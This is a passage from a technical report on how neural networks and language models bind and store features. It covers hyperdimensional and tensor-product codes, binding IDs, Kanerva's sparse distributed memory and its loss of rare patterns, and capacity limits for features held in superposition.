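Rounding at every level is worse, because the majority of three ±1 vectors agrees with each of them on 75% of entries, which halves the signal. After four levels the separation is 100/16, or about 6, and keeping it constant would take four times as many dimensions per level instead of three. A program can avoid most of this loss by giving common inner structures their own codebook vectors and replacing each noisy result with the nearest clean vector before unbinding further, but this only works for structures known in advance.

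### Whether composites count as concepts

A million symbols can form about 500 billion different pairs, and a pair takes up dimensions only when a bundle contains it. Searching a bundle of 100 items for any possible pair, instead of any single symbol, only about doubles the required d. Binding does not raise k, the number of items that a vector can hold at once. A layer with this code stores a million concepts if "red square" counts as a use of two concepts, or about 500 billion if it counts as one.

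Zhang and McCoy use the same arithmetic to argue against treating every combination of a word and a grammatical slot as its own concept. They call the number of concepts natural language would then need "hopelessly large". Separate concepts would also leave out what "dog as subject" and "dog as object" have in common.

In the Othello network, a small trained example, linear probes read the board with 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels (own piece, opponent's piece or empty). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these directions with 64 vectors for squares, 3 for labels and a learned map that binds the two. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for labels, this probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. In a causal test, editing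 the network's activations through the probe changed the predicted legal moves almost exactly as the altered board required.

So the board could involve 192 concepts or 67. But the lower parameter count is weaker evidence for 67 than it seems. Only the differences between a square's three readings matter, so any linear readout needs only two directions per square, which already brings the parameters down to 67%. The shared structure accounts for the remaining reduction, which comes from using 52 dimensions for squares instead of 64.

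### Attention as binding

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each position in the text produces a query vector. An *attention head* compares this query with key vectors from the available positions and returns a weighted average of their value vectors. The result is added to the *residual stream*, a running sum of the layers' outputs. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets these parts in terms of hyperdimensional computing, with keys as roles, values as fillers, attention weights as performing a soft kind of unbinding, and the residual stream as a bundle.

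This is an analogy, and Dhayalkar presents it as a conceptual synthesis without an experiment to test it. The same essay lists where it fails:

- Learned embeddings and keys are not perfectly perpendicular.
- A single head often serves several functions, which causes interference.
- Attention can spread over many positions and blur separate bindings together.
- Mixing across layers entangles roles with fillers.

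Attention also differs from a bundle in that it keeps its keys and values in separate vectors at separate positions, instead of storing all the pairs in one sum. Its memory grows with the length of the text, whereas a bundle has d entries however many pairs it holds.

### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a decoder whose output is a hyperdimensional code. They generated 114,099 analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso" from pairs in 44 domains, and expanded them to 395,944 training inputs, partly by swapping keys with values. Each of 2,996 concepts received a random ±1 vector of length 4,096. For every input, the target was the rounded sum

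sign(Denmark ∘ krone + Mexico ∘ peso).

The researchers trained a neural network, the decoder, to turn a language model's compressed activations into this target. They could then unbind Mexico from its output and look for peso among the codebook vectors. To check that the decoder wasn't just matching the training format, they tested it on analogies worded differently, as "a is to b as c is to d". They report that it extracted meaningful concepts across several language models.

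The code has more than enough capacity for this task. A correct concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the unbound vector, while random concepts vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The correct concept is therefore about 32 standard deviations above the random mean, so decoding errors would come almost entirely from the language model's activations or the trained decoder.

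But Bronzini and colleagues chose the multiplicative code as the training target, so successful decoding shows only that the activations contain information about the pairs. The language model may store that information differently. They also note that their main design maps activations to codes but not codes back to activations, which rules out causal tests. In a separate experiment, they used a two-way version to steer a model's text.

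### Testing a tensor-product code

Zhang and McCoy put vectors built from their theory into networks. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, then approximated the networks' activations by adding up tensor products of symbols and positions and applying a learned linear map. When they gave these approximations to the networks' decoders, the outputs were correct 99.97% of the time. In larger language models, they used constructed changes to the activations to swap the subject in sentences with a fixed subject–verb–object form. This had almost the same effect as copying activations from another sentence, with a correlation of 0.9998 across layers and positions in OLMo-2-13B.

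These results are causal, but they don't establish that the models use tensor products. The sentences contained 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and the constructed code in the swapping experiment had 128 dimensions for words. That is enough for the linear map to give every word–slot pair its own unrelated vector, so a plain sum of features such as 'linguist as subject' could fit equally well. An exploratory experiment gives better evidence for shared word codes, because the fitted code also worked for word–slot pairs left out of its training.

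### How language models link entities to attributes

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested how a model keeps track of which person goes with which country. They told the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds one tag, or *binding ID*, to the activation vectors at "Alice" and "France", and a different one at "Bob" and "Thailand". The model would then answer by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

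They estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap tags inside LLaMA-30B. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

| Change to the activations | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
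| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had practically no effect. Tags also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound the pairs in another way.

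These tags can be added because each word has its own activation vector. Adding would not work inside a single bundle, because the sum of Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and two copies of each tag is the same whichever person goes with whichever country. Adding also leaves "Alice" and "France" readable by ordinary linear probes, while multiplication would hide them.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended the causal evidence to texts in which each entity has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five dimensions captured which entity an attribute belonged to and which relation connected them, with entities and relations numbered by order of appearance. In the two main dimensions, the combinations of entity and relation formed a grid of cells. Moving an attribute's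 activation around this plane changed how strongly the model favoured that attribute as the answer, and the effect peaked in the attribute's own cell. Disturbing these dimensions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little or no effect.

A grid fits many combinations into very few dimensions, but neighbouring cells are close together. Feng and Steinhardt found that accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, when they moved two tags close to each other. Longer lists seem to cause the same problem. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using statements such as "Ann loves pie". They copied activations from a second prompt, designed so that different retrieval methods would lead to different answers. In lists of 20 entity groups, a group's position alone determined only about 20% of answers in the middle,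 and many of the errors were answers from nearby groups.

The models compensated with two more precise signals, one based on the word in the question and one that pointed directly to the answer word. A formula combining these with position matched the answer probabilities of a 2-billion-parameter model with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used two or three pairs, which are too few to expose the weakness of the position signal. The tests also cover only simple changes to the pairs. For example, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how models track objects that change places between boxes, but only through a single swap.

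Binding may not require attention. Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to match entities with attributes in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Swapping the estimated tags switched the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. The training data made more difference. When every word appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, the rate in the transformer fell to 44%, and with a vocabulary of five words it was 23%. It is still unknown how the network without attention does the matching.

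## What does sparse distributed memory say about storing rare patterns?

A bundle holds whatever a network is working with at the moment. The network's weights hold what it has learned, and how often something occurred can affect what they store. *Sparse distributed memory*, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988 as a mathematical model of human long-term memory, is a simple model in which we can calculate this effect. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) uses patterns of d = 1,000 bits and M = 1,000,000 storage locations as the standard example.

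### Writing and reading

An ordinary computer memory has one location for every address. With 1,000-bit addresses that would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ locations, so Kanerva builds only a million and gives each a fixed random address. The memory then works in three steps:

1. **Activation.** Compare the given address with all million location addresses, and activate every location that differs from it in at most 447 bits. Random addresses differ in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so only about 445 locations are close enough.
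2. **Writing.** Each location has 1,000 counters, which start at zero. In every active location, add 1 to a counter where the pattern has a 1, and subtract 1 where it has a 0.
3. **Reading.** Activate locations in the same way and add up their counters, one bit position at a time. The output is 1 where the total is positive and 0 elsewhere.

Each location therefore holds a bundle of all the patterns written to it. Reading at the address where a pattern was written retrieves all 445 copies of it, plus a few copies of many other patterns, which mostly cancel out. A pattern can serve as its own address, so that a damaged copy retrieves the whole pattern, or as the address of the next pattern in a sequence.

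### Why repeated reading converges

A slightly wrong address activates many of the same locations as the right one. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, recalculated the average number of shared locations for the radius in Kanerva's 1988 book, which was 451 bits:

| Bits in which two addresses differ | Locations they share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,072 |
| 100 | 286 |
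| 200 | 103 |
| 300 | 32 |
| 400 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 1.1 |

Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random patterns, each stored at its own address. Reading with a cue that has 100 wrong bits retrieves 286 copies of the target, which implies an output with about 31 wrong bits. Using that output as the next cue removes nearly all the remaining errors. A cue with 200 wrong bits retrieves too few copies and returns about 250 wrong bits, so reading again increases the errors further.

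Kanerva proved that repeated reading converges to a stored memory if the initial error is within what *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) calls "a generous range". Bricken and Pehlevan put the limit at 188 bits for these sizes, but the overlaps in the table suggest about 165.

### Signal, noise and capacity

Let T be the number of stored patterns and q the fraction of locations that an address activates. (Kanerva calls this fraction p, but this report uses p for a feature's frequency.) Reading at a pattern's exact address retrieves qM copies of that pattern and, on average, q²M copies of each other random pattern. With the radius at 447, that is 445 copies of the target and 0.2 of each other pattern.

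At any one bit, the target's copies all push the total in the same direction, while the other patterns push it up or down at random. If the overlaps vary like independent Poisson counts, each other pattern adds q²M + (q²M)² to the variance of the total, and variation in the target's own count adds qM. Altogether,

variance ≈ qM[1 + qT(1 + q²M)].

Dividing the signal, qM, by the square root of this gives the separation

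ρ = √( qM / [1 + qT(1 + q²M)] ).

For 10,000 patterns, the noise has a standard deviation of 53 and the signal-to-noise ratio ρ is 8.4, so a wrong bit is extremely unlikely. A small radius retrieves too few copies of the target, and a large one retrieves too many copies of other patterns. The best fraction of locations to activate, q, is about (2MT)^(−1/3), which is 0.000368 here.

In a large memory with a well-chosen radius, ρ is close to √(M/T). This has the same form as the separation for bundles, √(d/k), with storage locations in place of dimensions and stored patterns in place of active items. The pattern length d doesn't appear in √(M/T) because each bit position has its own counters. Long addresses still help keep random patterns far apart, but storing twice as many patterns at the same ρ requires doubling the number of locations, not d.

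For a memory with M locations, the capacity approaches M/z² patterns, where z is the separation needed for a given accuracy. Allowing one wrong bit in a thousand gives z = 3.09 and a limit of 10.5% of the number of locations. Kanerva gives 9.6% for the million-location memory, or 96,000 patterns. To return all 1,000 bits correctly 99% of the time, the same memory can hold only about 48,000. Noisy cues lower the capacity further. In practice, Kanerva advises storing between 1% and 5% as many patterns as there are locations.

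### What repetition does

So far, every pattern has been written once. Writing a pattern r times puts r copies in each of its locations, which multiplies its signal by r. It also multiplies the noise that the pattern adds when the memory reads anything else. If pattern i has been written rᵢ times, its separation is roughly

ρᵢ ≈ rᵢ √M / √(r₁² + … + r_T²).

This is the earlier formula for items of unequal strength in a bundle, with the number of writes as the strength. Suppose a memory with a radius of 447 and counters that have no upper limit stores 1,000 common patterns r times each and 9,000 rare patterns once each. The next table shows how well the memory returns a rare pattern from its exact address.

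| Writes per common pattern | Separation for a rare pattern | Wrong bits out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 170 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 390 |

The memory recalls the common patterns with almost no errors in every row. It loses the rare ones even though it still holds only 10,000 different patterns, about a tenth of its capacity.

More data would not help the memory recall rare patterns. If it writes a pattern every time the pattern occurs, doubling the data doubles every rᵢ and leaves the separations unchanged, so only relative frequency matters. For example, under Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies, the i-th most common pattern occurs 1/i as often as the most common one. The same million locations could then return only about the 200 most common patterns with one wrong bit in a thousand, compared with 96,000 patterns if all were equally common.

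A rare pattern is harder to recover if it resembles a common one. Kanerva stored nine versions of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% noise, and used a tenth noisy version as the cue. Repeated reading produced a nearly clean circle that was not among the stored versions. This is useful when the differences are noise, but the differences between a rare pattern and a common one may be meaningful. If two patterns differ in 100 bits, they share 286 of 1,072 locations in the overlap table. Four writes of the common pattern therefore outweigh a single write of the rare one on all the bits where they disagree, even at the rare pattern's own address. If the patterns differ in 200 bits, it takes 11 writes.

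Kanerva's counters have a limited range, for instance from −15 to 15. This caps the advantage of a common pattern, but it also lets later writes erase earlier ones. Once a common pattern has raised a counter to 15, writing a rare pattern can lower it to 14, but the next write of the common pattern returns it to 15 and erases the change.

According to *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015), the number of memories a network can store grows in proportion to its number of connections if connection strengths are unlimited. If each connection has only two possible strengths, the number of memories grows as the square root or even the logarithm of the number of connections, depending on how easily the connections change. Benna and Fusi recovered almost proportional growth by giving each connection a chain of hidden variables, ordered from fast-changing to slow-changing,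 with changes passing both ways along the chain.

In a memory that forgets, the stored copy of a rare pattern also has to stay readable until the pattern next occurs. If a single write stays readable for t further inputs, a pattern that occurs at random on a fraction p of inputs is readable about 1 − e^(−pt) of the time. If t = 10,000 and the pattern occurs on one input in 100,000, it is readable less than 10% of the time.

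### Hopfield networks and kernel memories

A *Hopfield network*, another classic model of memory, has d neurons, all connected to each other, and also stores patterns by addition. Bricken and Pehlevan describe it as a special case of Kanerva's memory in which each pattern has its own location and reading adds up all the patterns, weighted by their similarity to the cue. At an error rate of one bit in 200, it can store about 0.15d patterns, or 150 when d is 1,000. Kanerva's memory would hold about 140,000 at that error rate, but it uses a billion counters where the Hopfield network has a million weights, so the capacity per counter or weight is practically the same.

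Modern Hopfield networks raise the similarities to a power or exponentiate them before adding them, which suppresses poor matches. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022) also describes Kanerva's memory as a similarity measure followed by a function that separates good matches from bad ones. With an exponential, the capacity can grow exponentially with d. But in the usual two-layer form, every pattern has its own hidden unit, so the network still grows with the number of patterns.

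*Kernel Memory Networks* (Iatropoulos, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) answers a question closely related to how much of the loss of rare patterns comes from the storage itself and how much from writing by addition. It keeps the step that turns an address into a set of active locations, but chooses the contents by optimisation. For each output bit, it looks for the smallest weights that put every stored pattern on the correct side of a threshold by a fixed margin. The solution is still a weighted sum of the patterns, but with a separate coefficient for each pattern and bit. Kanerva's memory is the suboptimal case in which all the coefficients are 1.

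The best possible weights can store up to about two random patterns per location, compared with about 0.1 for simple addition, but at that limit they cannot tolerate noisy cues. Repetition has no effect on these weights, because a second copy of a pattern only repeats a condition they already have to meet. A pattern seen once therefore gets the same margin as one seen a thousand times. The locations have room for the rare patterns, so most of the damage in the repetition table comes from the writing rule.

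### Attention as a sparse distributed memory

Bricken and Pehlevan found a closer connection to language models. Reading from Kanerva's memory weights each stored pattern in proportion to the number of locations it shares with the cue. In the overlap table, this number at first falls by a factor of about three for each 100 bits of distance between pattern and cue, and then faster. The weights therefore fall roughly exponentially for the nearest patterns, which dominate the result. Attention also uses exponential weights. If the query and keys have length 1, each value's weight is proportional to e^(βc), where c is the cosine similarity of its key to the query and β sets how sharply attention favours the best match.

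The approximation has several conditions:

- The query and key vectors must have length 1, which standard transformers don't enforce.
- β must match the activation radius. A larger β corresponds to a smaller radius.
- The memory needs enough locations, placed where the data are. For attention with 64-dimensional keys, Bricken and Pehlevan assume one at each of the 2⁶⁴ possible addresses.

In simulations with up to 1,024 random patterns, the exponential weights and the true overlaps recovered noisy patterns about equally well. Both did much worse on the raw pixels of handwritten digits and small photographs, where many patterns are alike. A learned projection to 64 dimensions, similar to the one that produces keys in attention, improved recovery considerably.

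Bricken and Pehlevan then checked whether trained models use values of β that would suit a working memory. In translation models that normalise their queries and keys, the learned values ran from 10 to 25, between the optimal values for different goals, such as holding many patterns or tolerating noisy cues. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has no explicit β, so they inferred one for each attention head from the largest input to that head's exponential across eight texts. In the versions with 117 million and 774 million parameters, nearly all values were between 3 and 12.

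That fits the theory only loosely, and it is less convincing than the mathematical resemblance. The GPT-2 values are lower bounds, and the optimal values assume random patterns, but the model's keys aren't random. Many values of β would match some radius, so the check doesn't show that attention learned to be this kind of memory.

How well attention retrieves a rare pattern depends strongly on β. If one key matches the query exactly and r other keys each match it with a cosine of 0.5, the exact match gets more weight than the others combined as long as r is below e^(β/2), which is about 4 for β = 3 and about 400 for β = 12. An attention head with a high β can therefore find something that occurred once in a long text, even among hundreds of partial matches.

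Later work has mostly applied the idea to other problems. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) relates the memory to ordinary multilayer networks to help them learn new tasks without losing old ones. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) reports that a network based on the memory forgot earlier groups of image classes gradually, while a standard ReLU network forgot them catastrophically. Bricken's thesis also restates the memory's link to attention.

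### What carries over to trained networks

Sparse distributed memory has a fairly similar layout to part of a transformer. Kanerva points out that the memory is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. The location addresses are the first set of weights, the active locations are the hidden units that are on, and the counters are the second set of weights. Transformers have feed-forward layers of the same general shape between their attention layers, and Bricken and Pehlevan interpret these as long-term memories. They cite an experiment in which learned key and value vectors replaced the feed-forward layers without loss of performance.

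However, Kanerva's addresses are random and fixed, whereas a transformer learns both sets of weights. If learning concentrates hidden units where data are plentiful, an unusual input may activate few of them and leave a weak trace. Bricken and Pehlevan cite a remedy for Kanerva's memory, adjusting the radius so that every address activates the same number of locations. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee anything similar.

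Kanerva's memory spreads its 96,000 patterns over a billion counters, and each reading returns only one of them, as a vector of 1,000 bits. Its capacity figures therefore don't measure how many features fit in a layer's activation vector. A network always needs weights to detect a feature that fires on one input in a million, but the feature takes up room in the activation vector only when it fires. A pattern written only once to Kanerva's memory is weak, whereas a network can represent a rare feature at full strength whenever it occurs.

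The effect of repetition in sparse distributed memory carries over least to gradient training, which doesn't store patterns by adding them up. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, so a pattern stops getting stronger once the network handles it well. In the simplest case, with squared error and patterns that share no weights, the error on a pattern with frequency p shrinks as e^(−cpn) after n inputs, where c depends on the learning rate. A pattern ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many inputs to learn but eventually becomes just as strong, whereas with addition it would stay ten times weaker.

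Gradient training can still leave rare patterns weaker than common ones, most obviously when it ends before the network has learned them. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling weights towards zero, also weakens rare patterns more. In the same simple case, a pattern's strength settles at p/(p + κ) of its full value, where κ measures the pull. Patterns whose frequency p is much higher than κ are almost unaffected, while one whose frequency is a tenth of κ reaches only 9% of full strength.

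## How many features can one layer hold and read back?

The calculations for bundles assumed random vectors and, mostly, a simple readout. A trained network can learn its directions, and later layers may use a better decoder, so its capacity could be higher. The answer also depends on what "capacity" means. Shi and colleagues list seven meanings, three of which are easy to confuse: how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into d dimensions, how much those directions must overlap, and how many features can be active at once before a decoder fails to recover them.

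The running example has d = 4,096 dimensions and m = 1,000,000 features. Each feature's direction has 4,096 entries, each randomly +1/64 or −1/64, so its length is 1.

### How many directions fit

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a linear map can take any n points into a space with on the order of log(n)/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by at most a fraction ε. If the points are the tips of m perpendicular arrows, the result is m nearly perpendicular arrows in far fewer dimensions.

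Random directions are enough for this. In the standard calculation, which Garg and colleagues also use, two random directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above μ stays below 1 as long as

m < e^(dμ²/4).

For d = 4,096, this gives:

| Largest overlap allowed (μ) | Random directions that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28,000 |
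| 0.12 | 2.5 million |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.30 | 10⁴⁰ |

Doubling d squares each of these numbers, which is what people mean when they say that a layer has room for exponentially many features.

Cleverer placement can't improve much on this. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proved that for nearly all useful values of ε, some sets of points need on the order of log(n)/ε² dimensions, even if the map is nonlinear. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the remaining cases by replacing log(n) with log(2 + ε²n). For a million points and ε = 0.12, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 9.6.

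But these results concern pairs of directions. An activation vector is a sum of many directions, and small overlaps can add up.

### The overlap that no arrangement avoids

The *Welch bound* gives a minimum for the largest overlap between m directions of length 1:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

This follows from the m × m table of dot products wᵢ · wⱼ. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to m. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which also add up to m. The squares of these eigenvalues therefore add up to at least m²/d, and the squared entries of the table have the same sum. Subtracting the m diagonal entries leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the squared overlaps. The largest of these m(m − 1) squared overlaps is at least their average, which is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

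In the example, the bound is 0.0156. Random directions have a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of 1/64, which is also 0.0156, so their average crosstalk is practically the lowest possible. Only their extremes are worse, since the largest of the 500 billion overlaps is probably about 0.11. The chance that any overlap exceeds 0.12 is below 1%.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same floor applies to any linear readout, even one that uses separate directions for reading, provided each reading is scaled so that a feature contributes 1 to its own. Without this scaling, a readout could reduce its crosstalk to almost nothing by shrinking every reading, including the signal. The paper also reports that seven random codes had average squared crosstalk within 0.05% of the floor, so a trained network that comes close to the floor has not necessarily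 learned an efficient arrangement.

A related limit applies to R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder explains. Shi and colleagues show that if m features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the best linear decoder from d dimensions leaves at least m − d of their total variance m unexplained. The average R² is therefore at most d/m. This limit is ½ for two features in one dimension, as in the earlier example, and about 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

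This result mostly reflects how R² treats rare features, rather than a failure of linear readouts. If 100 features are active on each input, a given feature is off 99.99% of the time, and slight crosstalk on all those inputs outweighs the feature's own small variance. The best linear decoder therefore shrinks its readings to about 1/244 of their size, so a feature that is present reads as roughly 0.004. Shrinking doesn't change which readings stand out, and a threshold can still detect the feature.

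### Linear storage and linear reading

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if it stores features linearly and a decoder must recover each one to within ε. They allow any combination of at most k active features, with strengths between −1 and 1. The number of dimensions needed depends on whether the decoder must also be linear.

By a result from compressed sensing, a nonlinear decoder can recover all the strengths exactly from about k log(m/k) dimensions if the code is suitable. The standard decoder, *basis pursuit*, finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. For the three features in a plane, subtracting the lowest reading gave exactly this solution, given that strengths can't be negative.

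*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proved that the order k log(m/k) is the best possible for decoders that tolerate small errors. This holds even if the code is random and the decoder only has to succeed with constant probability on each input.

A linear decoder computes one dot product per feature. If no overlap exceeds μ, then k active features shift any reading by at most kμ, so an overlap of ε/k is small enough. Substituting this into the formula for random directions gives a sufficient dimension of about

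d = 4k² ln(m) / ε².

In the example, with overlaps up to 0.12, four active features can shift a reading by at most 0.48. The error is therefore guaranteed to stay below 0.5 when up to four of the million features are active at once. Guaranteeing the same for eight active features by this argument would take four times as many dimensions.

### Why the square of k is unavoidable

The argument so far shows only that k² log m dimensions are enough. A better code, with reading directions chosen separately from the writing directions, might need far fewer. Garg and colleagues rule this out by proving that every linear scheme needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Suppose that d is smaller than this:

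1. Put the crosstalk into an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ · wⱼ, the response of feature i's readout to feature j. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the rank of the table is at most d.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon, a stronger relative of the Welch bound, says that an n × n table with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η must have a rank of at least about log(n)/(η² log(1/η)). Set η to roughly ε/k. Because d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must contain a pair with crosstalk above ε/k.
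3. Draw a link between any two features with that much crosstalk in either direction. Turán's theorem, a classic result about graphs, gives the minimum number of links when every group of a certain size contains one. Here there are so many that some readout must receive large crosstalk from at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active, together they shift the reading by more than ε, so the decoder fails.

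Applying a threshold to the reading doesn't help, because Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for readouts that only detect whether an on/off feature is present, as long as k is below √m. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help either, because neither can reverse the order of two readings. If some input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold classifies both correctly.

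### Reading directions can differ from writing directions

The proof works with crosstalk between reading and writing directions because overlaps between the writing directions alone can be misleading. Suppose that we add two dimensions to the million random directions cᵢ and use

wᵢ = (cᵢ, 3, 0) for writing and vᵢ = (cᵢ, 0, 3) for reading.

The extra entries add nothing to vᵢ · wⱼ, which still equals cᵢ · cⱼ, so every reading is exactly as good as before. But any two writing directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two reading directions. A feature's own reading and writing directions have a similarity of only 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove that this can happen using a similar construction that doesn't reserve any dimensions.

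These vectors are unusually long, at √10 instead of 1. Garg and colleagues show that if both sets of vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, a feature's reading and writing directions must nearly coincide, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders learn separate encoder and decoder weights, and there has been some confusion about which give a feature's "true" direction. On this account, a feature has two directions, one for reading and one for writing.

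### Every combination, or a typical one

Garg and colleagues' guarantee covers only four active features out of a million, while the bundles handled 100 items with little trouble, because the guarantee must hold even for the combinations that overlap worst. The bundle calculations assumed that the active items were chosen independently of the random directions.

For practically any feature in the example, we can find eight others whose overlaps with it add up to more than 0.5. If those eight are active and the feature is absent, it still appears present. But a million features form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of eight, and a random group shifts the reading by only about 0.04.

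For a typical combination, the calculation is much the same as for bundles. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that all m readings are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The example can have 26 features active at once with an error below 0.5 and a 99% chance of success. Vompa checked this kind of estimate in simulations with up to 24 active features and 4,096 features in total. The failure rates approached those predicted by a normal approximation as failures became rare.

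To cover every combination, we multiply the chance of failure for one set by the number of possible sets, about (em/k)^k. The logarithm of that number is roughly k ln(m/k), which contributes the second factor of k. A careful version of this calculation guarantees five active features instead of four, so the true limit for these random directions is between five and seven.

With 100 active features, crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.16. A detection threshold of 0.5 then gives a false positive for any given absent feature on about one in 1,500 inputs. That may be tolerable for someone monitoring one feature, but checking every feature would produce nearly 700 false positives per input.

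The same distinction explains how ReLU decoders can work well despite the lower bound. In the example with two features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder fails only when both fire. The code therefore can't meet a guarantee for every input with k = 2, but an average weights the failure by its probability, p². *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) separates definitions of linear representation partly along these lines. One requires a small error on every input, and another, following Elhage and colleagues, requires a small average error after a ReLU.

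Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove that a ReLU decoder can, with high probability, identify exactly which features are active in a layer with d dimensions and m features. This holds for up to the order of d/log m active features, provided that features fire independently and their directions overlap evenly and weakly enough. For the same decoder to succeed on every combination of k active features, k can be at most of the order of √d.

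The ideal code for the stricter requirement would have every overlap at exactly the minimum size, 1/64.1 in the example. Even that code could handle only 32 active features, because overlaps of the same sign would then add up to half the signal. No such code exists at exactly these sizes, since the reciprocal of the overlap would have to be an odd whole number. The theorem for typical inputs has cautious constants. It guarantees about 16 active features for the ideal code and none for the random one, although Vompa's bound gives 26 for the random code.

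All of these average results assume either that the active set is unrelated to the overlaps or that features fire independently. As with bundles, the assumption fails if related features have similar directions and tend to be active together. Bad combinations may then be common, and the worst-case figure could be more relevant than the average. Training could also make bad combinations rarer by keeping apart the directions of features that often occur together.

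### What a better decoder gains

Basis pursuit is much less sensitive to the choice between typical and worst cases. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, worked out the constants for random directions with normally distributed entries. When m is much larger than d, exact recovery of a typical combination takes about

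d = 2k ln(m/d),

and exact recovery of every combination takes about

d = 2ek ln(m/(d√π)), where e ≈ 2.72.

Both requirements are linear in k. In the example, the first gives about 370 active features and the second about 150, though the second formula somewhat overestimates the number at finite sizes.

Exhaustive search could recover even more active features. With normally distributed entries, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to determine the strengths of k active features uniquely, so 4,096 dimensions are enough for 2,047. But the decoder would have to test every possible set of active features, which is infeasible, and the result assumes that the activation vector is known exactly.

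The table compares the readouts for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Decoder | What it must get right | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products | Every reading, for every combination | 5 to 7 |
| Dot products | Every reading, for a typical combination | 26 |
| Dot products | One chosen reading, for a typical combination | 100 |
| Basis pursuit | Every strength, for every combination | below 150 |
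| Basis pursuit | Every strength, for a typical combination | 370 |
| Exhaustive search | Every strength, for every combination, with unlimited precision | 2,047 |

These decoders all have the exact list of directions. A single layer can't run basis pursuit, but several layers could refine an estimate step by step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms, but nobody has shown to what extent trained language models use them.

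Some evidence from a trained model suggests that decoding in several steps recovers more than decoding in one step. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, a language model, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when their reconstructions replaced its activations. An ordinary autoencoder, which picks its active latents in one step, raised the loss by 0.100. One that selected 32 latents one at a time, subtracting each before selecting the next, raised it by only 0.041. But a third design, which corrected all its estimates jointly over 16 steps, raised it by 0.132. Vompa attributes the advantage of subtraction to a few very strong activations that would otherwise obscure the weaker ones.

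### How much numerical precision matters

With unlimited precision, one dimension would be enough to encode a million on/off features. If feature i adds 2⁻ⁱ to the activation when it is on, the activation's binary digits show which features are on. This code is linear, but the last feature changes the activation by only 2^(−1,000,000), so even tiny amounts of noise would make it unreadable.

Any realistic limit therefore has to include precision. Shi and colleagues give a simple counting bound. If each entry lies between −R and R and a decoder can distinguish values that are Δ apart, the number of distinguishable activation vectors is at most

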